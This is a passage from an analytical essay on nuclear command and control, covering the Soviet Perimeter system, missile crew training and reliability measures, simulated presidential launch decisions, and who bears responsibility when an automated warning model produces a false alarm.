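Podvig doubts that it matters much at this stage whether an officer turns the key or the signal goes straight to the circuit, if the crew's instructions are to launch when a red light comes on. He has a point about a crew trained to follow procedure, particularly one that can see only the light. But he also recounts an incident from Yarynich's book in which the rocket forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness. The others recognised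 the error, but an automatic circuit would have acted on the command. However, the officers in those divisions could presumably check with colleagues, while the bunker crew would have to decide after losing contact with the people most able to correct them.

### When people made each decision

Perimeter spread one decision over three moments, which might be decades apart.

| When | Who decided | What they decided | Could anyone undo it? |
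|---|---|---|---|
| Years before | Engineers and the General Staff | Which signals count as an attack, how long a silence counts as lost contact, and whether a crew has the last word | Yes, in peacetime |
| In the crisis | The leadership | Whether to issue the preliminary command | Probably, while the links worked |
| After the strike | The bunker crew | Whether to send up the command missiles | Not after the missiles in the silos had left |

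Perimeter delegated launch authority only when stated conditions were met. Blair compared it to American pre-delegation, which depended on similar conditions. The Soviet system used sensors to check the conditions and gave launch authority to a few duty officers, while the American one relied on senior commanders to establish whether they had been met.

### Did it make a hasty launch less likely?

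Yarynich's main argument for Perimeter was that it kept leaders from launching in haste. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and nothing would launch. If it was true, retaliation would come even if he was dead. On this argument, issuing the preliminary command resembles sending bombers to the fail-safe point, a first step that does little harm if the alarm is false.

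Perimeter also waited for much better evidence than a launch on warning relies on. It looked for shaking ground and raised radiation levels, which the sunlight that fooled the satellite in 1983 could not have caused.

Under the rule for acting on a doubtful warning, the chance that it is true must exceed *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the loss from a mistaken launch and *L* is the loss from waiting. *L* has two parts: the missiles that the attack destroys and the ability to give orders to the rest. Perimeter protects only the second, so it halves *L* if the two parts are equal. For a leader who thought a mistaken launch exactly as bad as losing both, Perimeter would have raised the probability needed for launch from 50 to 67 per cent. This reduces the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, but the pressure to use the silo missiles before they are destroyed remains.

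It is also doubtful that Soviet officers relied on Perimeter in this way. Podvig holds that from the early 1970s their main plan was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, disagreed, saying that all their calculations assumed a launch before the American warheads landed. He described radars confirming an attack 14 minutes before the first impact and a launch order reaching every site in 13 seconds. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because informed people did not trust the command system to survive an attack. If either Korobushin or Surikov was right, Perimeter was a reserve in case everything else failed, and may have done little to calm anyone. The way the Soviet warning chain worked better supports Podvig's view, but a frightened leader might not have followed a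 plan to ride out an attack.

### What the conditions could not decide

In *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Thompson quotes Yarynich praising the system because "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." But that responsibility went to the officers in the bunker and the people who had written their launch conditions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes retaliatory authority passing to a single man with a launch button, while Hoffman describes three or four officers, who would not have had to decide alone.

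A president who waits until after an attack to respond can ask who fired, how many weapons landed and whether an offer to stop the war has arrived. Perimeter's reported launch conditions cover none of this. A seismic sensor cannot tell an American warhead from a Chinese one. It also cannot tell a single accidental explosion from the start of a large attack, although a designer could require several explosions in different places. The reported conditions also include no option between launching everything and launching nothing.

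That gap reflected policy. Korobushin said that Soviet forces never planned limited strikes, even in theory, and would have answered any American nuclear weapon with full force. He had proposed exercises with limited strikes, but Akhromeyev refused. If a small attack had killed the leadership, a crew might therefore have sent an order to fire every remaining missile. The officers could have refused to send it, but the conditions gave them no reason to. They would also have had to judge the purpose of the war with almost no information.

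### A secret system deters no one

Perimeter might have discouraged the United States from trying to win a war by killing the Soviet leadership, but only if Americans knew about it. Belyakov understood this, and his 1985 proposal for full automation added, in parentheses, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig compared it to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and delays announcing it.

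The Soviet government never announced Perimeter. American intelligence watched the 1984 exercise, but the system's purpose became public only in October 1993, when Blair described it in the *New York Times*. According to The Independent, other specialists told the newspaper that his theory was unlikely but not impossible. An American planner considering a strike on Moscow in 1985 would probably not have taken Perimeter into account.

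Perimeter could still serve its other purpose, reassuring Soviet leaders, while it was secret. This could prevent a mistaken Soviet launch, but the system could not deter the American attack it was built to answer if the Americans did not know it existed.

As Podvig reads the 1985 proposal, the Soviet leadership would have issued the preliminary command when a crisis began and told the adversary it had done so. The adversary might have backed down, but it might also have seen an order that readied Soviet forces as preparation for an attack.

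### What Russian officials have said since

In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to reach launchers when no other link worked, which matches Podvig's account of it as a communication system. According to The Moscow Times (2020), President Vladimir Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

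In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, used the system's nickname as a threat, reminding President Trump how dangerous the "legendary 'Dead Hand'" could be. Trump replied by ordering two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*. The system may now deter an attack because it is widely known, but Medvedev's remark also drew a military response.

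In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish organisation Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published a joint investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. They searched about 2.5 million Russian documents and public records, including government procurement files. Starting in 2018, the military bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site, which has at least 24 underground chambers. The *Sunday Times* and Danwatch presented the building work as a reactivation of Perimeter, while the Dossier Center avoided that claim. The Insider quotes a Colonel Andreyev, who wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.

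Podvig rejects the word "reactivated". A chronology on a military unit's poster dates the start of construction to 1982, and he concludes that the site has operated for some time and never closed. Andreyev's date is compatible with this history if it refers to new equipment at an old site. Podvig says that a command post that can survive an attack is a normal part of any nuclear force.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can now work in an "automated" mode, in which equipment assists people, and in an "automatic" mode, which needs no people. Podvig answers that the automatic mode is not new. Khalin described what the equipment can do, and no Russian official has publicly said that the military would run it without a crew.

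Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the chain, where computers help assess a warning and officials decide whether to issue the preliminary command. If software made that decision, a false alarm could switch Perimeter on. A launch would still require the explosions and the loss of contact, but in automatic mode no person would then decide whether to launch.

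## Training missile crews and rehearsing launch decisions

Podvig questioned whether Perimeter's crew differed much from a circuit. The same doubt applies to the crews of American silo-based missiles, who train to recognise a valid order and carry it out within minutes. Warning officers and presidents do have to use judgment, but their drills may prepare them for the wrong situation.

### How the Air Force trains a launch crew

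Launch officers are mostly lieutenants and captains. They train for several months at Vandenberg in California, where they learn the equipment and practise in a replica of the underground control capsule, and then join one of three missile bases. After their commanders certify them, they work 24-hour shifts in pairs. Between shifts they go back to the simulator, where instructors combine launch drills with equipment faults.

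A launch drill has roughly these steps.

1. *Copying.* Both officers write down the coded message as it arrives.
2. *Decoding and validating.* They work out what the message means and check that its format is correct.
3. *Authenticating.* They compare part of the message with a code from a safe that neither of them can open alone.
4. *Unlocking.* They enter the code that unlocks the missiles and set the attack plan and launch time.
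5. *Turning the keys.* They turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach.

Evaluators time the drill and mark departures from the checklist as errors. The rules are equally formal for crews who would launch the missiles from aircraft if the capsules were lost. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Airborne Launch Control System (ALCS) Crew Training and Certification* (2026) begins by making compliance mandatory. The written rules for crews who carry out test launches leave some room for judgement about how to do the task, but not about whether to do it. Air Force Global Strike Command (2023) tells these crews to use "sound professional judgment" in any circumstances its instruction does not cover.

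Twice a year the Air Force also rehearses with real missiles in their silos. Crews go through the whole procedure, including turning the keys, and stop just short of firing.

### Measuring a crew's reliability

US Strategic Command's instruction SI 526-01, issued in June 2020, sets out how the armed services must test nuclear weapons and report the results. Peter Hayes obtained a censored copy for the Nautilus Institute. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes its measure of "command and control procedures" (CCP) reliability. This is the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a nuclear weapon within the system's time limit. The measure covers the whole period from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon. In symbols,

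CCP reliability = P(crew receives a valid order) × P(crew completes every action in time, given the order)

The Air Force, which has the silo missiles and bombers, and the Navy, which has the submarines, each choose how to calculate the reliability figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The method can change the result considerably. If crews failed 10 of 1,000 tests in past years and 5 of 50 this year, a cumulative average would give a reliability of 98.6 per cent, while an average over the latest year would give 90 per cent.

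Strategic Command uses the CCP figure to spot deficiencies and trends but leaves it out when calculating whether a weapon will reach its target. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew acts on a valid order 85 per cent of the time. The combined figure is 76.5 per cent, but planners would still estimate 90. He fears that such estimates give commanders, and especially presidents, false confidence and make them more willing to use nuclear weapons.

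The definition also does not distinguish between reasons for a crew being late. If two officers stopped to ask whether an order made sense and missed the time limit, their pause would lower the figure just as a broken radio would. The time limit in SI 526-01 implies that hesitation is a fault, though the document does not state this explicitly. The measure covers only the "always" half of what planners demand of nuclear command and leaves out the chance that a crew would act on an invalid order.

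It is reasonable to ask how much reliability the Air Force would lose if crews did hesitate. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch, so if each crew independently has a chance *h* of holding back, the chance that the missiles stay in their silos is

P(no launch) = h⁵ + 5h⁴(1 − h)

| Chance that each crew holds back | Chance that the squadron does not launch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% |
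| 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 74% |

Occasional hesitation by individual crews would therefore have almost no effect on a launch. The missiles would probably stay in their silos only if most crews doubted the same order, which is most likely if something about the order was plainly wrong. But if an attack had already destroyed three of the five capsules, both remaining crews would have to vote to launch, and a 5 per cent chance of each holding back would stop the launch almost 10 per cent of the time. Planners who expect to fight under attack have a reason to want every crew to act, although that reason is much weaker for an order given in calm conditions.

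### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to become a launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It said a launch officer did not need to know such things, and Hering replied that his conscience required it. In 1975 a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his career ended.

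The Air Force had serious reasons for refusing to let crews decide whether to launch. Officers in a sealed capsule know almost nothing about the crisis, so their doubts would rest mostly on temperament. About 45 crews are on duty at any time, and if each judged the order for itself, the result would depend partly on who was working. Many people would also object to a lieutenant overruling an elected president.

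But none of this answers Hering's question. Authentication shows that an order came through the proper channel, but it does not show whether the president who gave it had good reasons or was sane. If crews are not to ask about this, someone earlier in the chain must be able to. Lawyers review the prepared options in peacetime, and the president's advisers can object during the conference, but no adviser has a formal veto. The Air Force could have told Hering who was responsible for these checks and what they could do, but it would then have had to admit that there was no reliable check on the president's sanity when he gave an order.

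Removing judgement from the crews is therefore defensible only if judgement exists elsewhere. It is also an unusually pure form of control by design, because the Air Force uses training to decide beforehand what the person in the capsule will do.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, partly by texting one another the answers. Investigators had come across the evidence while looking into illegal drugs. Within weeks 92 officers, nearly half the launch officers on the base, were under suspicion. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers said they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, blamed a climate of stress and fear created by the demand for perfection.

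In March the Air Force removed nine officers from their commands, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also changed the monthly tests to pass/fail grading.

The scandal does not show that crews were unable to launch. When the Air Force retested its launch officers, the great majority passed, which suggests that most of the cheats knew the material well enough and were trying to gain the last few points. The written tests were also different from the exercises behind the CCP figure. But when everyone scores 100 on a test, commanders cannot use it to identify weak officers or confusing procedures. Officers who admitted uncertainty were at a disadvantage, and an honest score of 93 was seen as a failure.

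A perfect-score culture teaches a poor habit to anyone who handles warnings. Warning officers need to say when they do not know, and such a culture would not reward them for it. Launch crews can perhaps manage with the habit, because their task has a right answer at every step.

### Drills in which the attack is real

Missile warning crews usually rehearse responding to real attacks, since the system exists to detect them. But every strategic alarm crews have received on duty so far has been false, so an officer may have responded correctly to dozens of simulated attacks without ever practising for a false alarm.

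Psychologists have studied how the frequency of a target changes what people report. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later simulated baggage screening in which 98 per cent of the bags contained a target. Volunteers raised more false alarms and became much slower to say that a bag was clear.

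In both directions the volunteers told the two kinds of picture apart about as well as before, but they had moved their alarm threshold. The theory behind the formula for alarm thresholds predicts this shift. Suppose harmless and hostile signals produce readings that follow two bell curves, with averages three standard deviations apart. The table shows how often an observer trying to be right as often as possible would make each kind of mistake.

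| Share of signals that are hostile | Hostile signals missed | Harmless signals reported as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, as in a drill | 0.3% | 42% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 1%, as on duty | 51% | 0.1% |

The observer's eyesight and the signals are the same in every row. An officer who bases his expectations on drills will tend to believe a false alarm, while one who bases them on ordinary duty will tend to dismiss a real attack. Nobody knows which influence is stronger in warning crews.

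People sometimes become more willing to report a target as it becomes rarer. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As they cut the share of blue dots from half to 6 per cent, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Feedback seems to explain why this result differs from earlier findings. Levari's participants never learned whether they were right, and in 2021 he, Wolfe and others found that people who did learn the answers became less willing to report targets as they grew rarer, as in the earlier studies. Warning officers find out within minutes that an alarm was false, so long duty is more likely to make them increasingly disbelieve alarms.

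These were laboratory tasks, with hundreds of pictures in a session and nothing at stake, while warning officers work in teams and can consult other sensors. They also see real launches on most shifts, so they are well practised at recognising a missile, but they have never had to recognise an attack on their own country while on duty.

### Playing a president with minutes to decide

Leaders rehearse even less than officers do. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation to see how people would behave in the president's place. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data from September to December 2021. Weiner (2024), in *Testing the Assumptions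 of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations.

*15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021), a Guardian article, describes what a participant experiences. A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer leads the president to a lift. In the situation room below, a voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at the American silos, and that two million Americans may die. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general on a screen says that all the silo missiles will be lost unless the president decides before the clock runs out, and a silent aide lays three options on the table.

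| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Limited strike on missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Larger strike on nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Strike that adds war industries and the leadership | 30–45 million |

Kütt told Borger that the great majority had chosen one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. Accounts of the exact share differ. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds, while the Financial Times has reported 90 per cent. Different groups of participants, or different ways of counting a delayed strike, could explain the gap. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, but the entry lists no related publication. The percentages are therefore best read as showing that most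 people launched.

Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only if the first warheads landed. He took some minutes to remember that he was in command and could have the siren turned off, and he could not be sure what he had missed while it sounded. Weiner thought some people chose an option just to end the experience.

The experiment has limits as a test of how a president would decide. No real lives depended on the participants' choices, most had presumably never thought through the decision, and the scenario pushed them towards a choice. A president might also have better advice, since the head of Strategic Command would be on the line and could discuss doubts about the sensors. But Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. The others sometimes joined tabletop discussions or sent someone in their place, so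 a real president might be no better prepared than the Washington officials in the experiment.

The options people were given may have mattered as much as the stress. In a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Weiner told some people that they could decline to launch and gave others only a list of strikes. More people declined when told they could, and the increase came mainly from those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Another team, which included Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, asked about a war with Iran. More people chose a strike that killed 100,000 civilians when the options also included one that killed two million, even though they could choose not to strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in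 the Texas National Security Review, also describes how one option makes another look acceptable by comparison.

The president's "black book" is such a list, and military planners write it years before it is used. A president who picks the mildest strike may believe he has chosen restraint, though the planners determined much of his choice when they wrote the list. These results are a strong reason to distrust control in the moment at the top of the chain, where a person decides under time pressure from a summary and a set of options. They are much weaker evidence about officers lower down. The NORAD staff and Petrov, who could look at sensor reports or knew the machine's faults, were right. A false alarm is therefore best stopped before the conference reaches the president.

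### What false alarms in drills would change

Training is a form of human control set in advance when it increases what a person can notice and do during the event, but it removes control when it teaches one response to whatever appears on the screen. The crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot operators of 2003 had a good deal of training, but it had prepared them poorly for the aircraft they faced.

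The simplest improvement for warning crews would be to make many drills false alarms with different causes, such as test data on a live line, a fault in a shared computer, a research rocket, or a real missile test during a software failure. Some drills should leave out information, for example because a radar is down for repair, and end before anyone knows whether the warning was real. Chatham House (2023) recommends reducing overconfidence through simulations, calibration exercises and "premortems", in which people imagine that a decision has gone badly and work out why.

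Calibration means comparing how sure people were with how often they were right. Trainers could ask each officer for the probability of an attack and score it with

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for a false alarm, and a low average is good. In 20 drills of which half are attacks, an officer who always answers zero averages 0.5. One who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25, and one who says 80 per cent for the attacks and 20 per cent for the false alarms averages 0.04. Drills of this kind could separate good judgement from habitual disbelief. They would also give officers practice in reporting doubt, which Petrov kept from his superiors.

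In an experiment that Wolfe's group published in 2007, people searching for rare targets kept a sensible threshold for reporting one if they had short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned the answer each time. Similar practice might help warning crews, but it would have to include both simulated attacks, to counter the disbelief that comes from duty, and simulated false alarms, to counter the belief that comes from drills.

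One objection is that crews who had practised doubting warnings might spend minutes doing so in a real attack, when bombers and tankers need to move. Trainers can test this by timing drills, and the delay matters less if the first steps are reversible. More exercises would also mean more simulated attacks running on equipment near the live system, as in November 1979. Officers also know when they are in a drill, and concealing this would be far too dangerous because it would put an unannounced false attack on the screens of a nuclear command.

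No drill could teach launch crews to judge a president's reasons, but they need a different addition to their training, practice in refusing messages that fail authentication. Instructors may well include this already. Strategic Command could then publish a limit on the chance that a crew acts on an invalid order, which is the second half of its own standard. As with the test for missed launches, about 300 correct refusals in a row would show that the chance is below one in 100, and a force with dozens of crews on duty could record that many in simulators fairly quickly.

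Weiner proposes requiring advisers to always present the president with the option not to launch, with the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strike options. This would cost nothing and would take away none of the president's power. Every adversary already knows that a president can decline to launch, so the requirement seems unlikely to weaken deterrence by making the country look weak. Rehearsals would also help if they included some false warnings, because a president who practised only real attacks might just learn to choose a strike more quickly.

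## Who answers for choices made in advance

A president who picks from a list of strikes shares the decision with the planners who wrote the list. If the strike was a mistake, an inquiry would have to work out how much responsibility the planners bore. Past inquiries offer little guidance. American investigators of the 1980 alarms named nobody, the Soviet panel of 1983 blamed assembly technicians, and the Vincennes inquiry found no culpable conduct in the Navy. An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer for an order that other people's settings had made dangerous.

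### One false alarm and six people

Suppose a country's missile-warning model keeps mistaking oil-well fires for launches. In spring an engineer retrains it, and the new version ignores the fires because it gives less weight to heat and more to motion. In October, low sunlight on a line of drifting clouds produces 40 bright, moving spots, and the model reports 40 launches with 99 per cent confidence. The radar that could have been used to check the report is out of service. A procedure that a planner wrote two years earlier allows the duty officer to declare high confidence on satellite data alone during a crisis if the model's rating is above 98 per cent, and he does so. The head of state orders a few missiles to strike an enemy base. The other government realises what has happened and does not retaliate, which makes an inquiry possible.

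| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Retraining had shifted weight from heat to motion | The training data, or the choice to retrain instead of writing a rule for the fires |
| Tester | The model passed every recording, but none showed clouds in low sun | Could have asked for more recordings or refused to pass the model |
| Approving board | The pass rate, but not the gap in the recordings | Could have asked about gaps, or run the old and new versions side by side |
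| Planner | Models make mistakes and radars need repairs | The rule that let one type of sensor suffice |
| Duty officer | The rating, the missing radar and the tense news, but nothing about the retraining | Could have reported doubt, though the procedure had no category for it |
| Head of state | The officer's "high confidence" and a list of options | Could have waited, since the country had submarines at sea |

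Any one of the six could have prevented the strike. The engineer knew the most about the model's weakness but had no say in what an alarm would lead to, while the head of state could have stopped the strike with a single order but had never heard of the retraining.

### Four accounts of responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are usually considered responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict everything the machines will do, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the results. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for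 the deaths it causes. With autonomous weapons, he argued, nobody can, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict it, and a machine cannot be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Nobody in the hypothetical foresaw that clouds would look like missiles, so on this account nobody may be responsible for the alarm. The main objection is that people who put an unpredictable system into service choose to take that risk and can answer for that choice, even if they could not foresee the outcome. The objection is stronger here than against the weapons Sparrow had in mind, because the model's weights were fixed before the board approved them, the tester knew what the recordings lacked, and human beings ordered the strike. Camilla Cooper, a Norwegian legal scholar, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022)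 that if developers or operators can no longer predict what a weapon will do, its legal review should stop it from entering service. On her view, unpredictability does not excuse anyone afterwards.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, rather than assigning all the responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation collectively. Officials are responsible if their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, and the presence of other contributors does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

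All six people pass the causal test, so whether each is responsible depends on their excuses. The duty officer's ignorance of the retraining is a good excuse. The board's ignorance of the gap in the recordings is a poor one, because its job was to ask. The main objection to Thompson's method is that it may leave nobody responsible. If the tester had disclosed the gap, the board had weighed it sensibly and the planner had consulted the best engineers, the strike would still have happened, yet each person could have a good excuse.

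The operator nearest the machine often absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In the hypothetical, the tapes would record the duty officer declaring high confidence but nothing from the board. Petrov's reprimand over his logbook fits this pattern.

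Elish identifies unfair blame but gives no test for fair blame. Without one, officers could cite the crumple zone in every case and never have to answer for anything. Operators sometimes do have real control. Investigators of the 2024 friendly-fire shooting found that the captain of Gettysburg had enough information to hold his fire, despite faulty equipment and poor training.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", people must be able to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use who understands or can understand what the system can do, and who appreciates that others may justifiably hold them to account for the system's effects.

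The model fails the tracking condition because it classified a cloud as a missile. The result for the tracing condition is less obvious. The engineer understood the model but not the procedure that relied on its rating, and the planner who understood the procedure did not know that anyone would retrain the model. Only the board could have understood both, and nobody had asked it to review the procedure. On a strict reading, the warning system was therefore already outside meaningful human control in spring, months before the alarm.

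Critics can object that the condition is too easy to meet, since one well-informed person anywhere in the chain is enough and "able to understand" can be read loosely. It may also be too hard to meet in practice. General Hyten could not explain why the American command system was so resilient, and probably nobody else could have explained the whole system. Tracing still seems the most useful of the four accounts before an accident, because an organisation can check in peacetime whether anyone meets the condition. Thompson's questions are more useful to an inquiry afterwards, and Elish's work is a warning about where investigators will be tempted to stop.

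Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* uses a three-stage scheme, close to the tracing idea, that divides control among developers, commanders and operators. It suggests that operators have in some ways the least control, which fits the hypothetical officer. But the scheme leaves out the board and the planner, who are neither developers nor commanders.

### What the law can reach

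Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if subordinates commit war crimes and the superior knew or should have known but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Cooper points out that a commander still has this duty when a subordinate uses an autonomous weapon. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and everyone in the hypothetical honestly believed that an attack was under way.

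The law also judges those who order an attack by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A 99 per cent rating on the screen therefore helps to excuse the duty officer and the head of state, although the strike might still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians was excessive. If the rating was wrong because of an earlier error, the people who made that error are also hard to hold legally responsible, because they ordered no attack.

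Civil law is not much help against developers in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

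A contract for a learned model may specify a false-alarm rate and leave the design to the company, and it is unclear whether that is precise enough. The duty to warn covers only known dangers, which also gives the company a reason not to look too hard for others.

Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the American government and companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because Congress had barred suits over the armed forces' wartime combat activities. The court extended that protection to the companies. If an engineer who is sued works for the government, federal law makes the government the defendant in his place. Presidents have immunity from civil suits over their official acts and, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for them.

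### Directive 3000.09 and warning software

American policy puts more weight on duties before use. The main document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lawyers must review each weapon, testers must try it under realistic conditions, and suitable tests must confirm that any later change has not degraded critical safety features. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must have a plan for detecting changes in its surroundings or its data.

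Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, targets or expected surroundings take it outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, stresses that it does not require a human "in the loop" for each shot. Horowitz argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a commander who authorises an autonomous aircraft's mission has exercised the necessary judgement and is accountable for the result.

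These duties would have helped in the hypothetical. Retraining the software to ignore oil-well fires would probably not have counted as a substantial change, but the testers would have had to check that it had not weakened anything important. However, the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. A missile in a silo can launch without any particular satellite, so warning software probably falls outside the definition. Even if the software counted as part of the missile system, it would not need the senior approvals, because a human chooses a nuclear missile's target.

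A Golden Dome interceptor in orbit that chose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon. The directive exempts supervised systems for the local defence of bases and vehicles, but a shield over a whole country is not really local. The interceptor would probably need both rounds of approval, and reviewers would have reason to examine the sensor software behind it. Oddly, the same satellite data could reach the president through the nuclear warning chain without any such review.

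A newer instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), extends further. Issued by the Department of War (the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department), it took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers all software in acquisition or operational use, including national security systems, a category that almost certainly includes missile warning. Developers "remain fully accountable" for code they generate or modify with AI, according to the instruction as quoted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

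But these rules mainly concern AI as a tool for writing programs. In the hypothetical, the engineer may have written every line by hand, and the fault was in the model's weights. Harper also describes a duty to set performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability" and monitor them in operation, which might cover the warning model itself. Officials responsible for intelligence and security have yet to set policy on how the instruction applies to national security systems.

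### Do the nuclear pledges reach an alarm threshold?

Seven nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea are not among them. The wording varies. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Russia reported that human judgement plays a "decisive role". China and the United States agreed in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain promised "human political control" of its own weapons. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

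The United States, Britain and France adopted the broadest formula in 2022, and American texts have since used narrower or looser ones.

| Text | What it covers | Does it reach an alarm threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the US, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Arguably |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions | No, because it begins after the decision |
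| US report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Unclear |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June 2026 | No AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate | No |

The important word in the formula is "informing." An alarm threshold determines whether the president hears anything at all, so setting one is critical to informing him in any ordinary sense. But the formula works badly for thresholds. If it requires only that a human set the number, every threshold since the first radars has met it, and so would a number that someone typed in years ago and forgot. If it requires a human to take part each time software applies the number, no warning system can meet it, because events below the threshold never reach a person. If the software missed an attack, the president would take the lack of an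 alarm to mean that nothing was happening, and no person would have approved the decision not to alert him.

A workable reading lies between these two. Someone now in office should know what the setting is, understand roughly what it lets through, and have the power to change it. The hypothetical system fails this test because the planner had written the 98 per cent rule for a model that no longer existed, and nobody had reviewed the rule since.

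The May 2026 text leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to", so a lawyer could argue that one human anywhere in the process is now enough. The omission may equally be an abbreviation, since the administration presented the report as reaffirming existing policy. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

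Congress could settle some of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would write the Directive 3000.09 reviews into law. Weapons would have to record their target-selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

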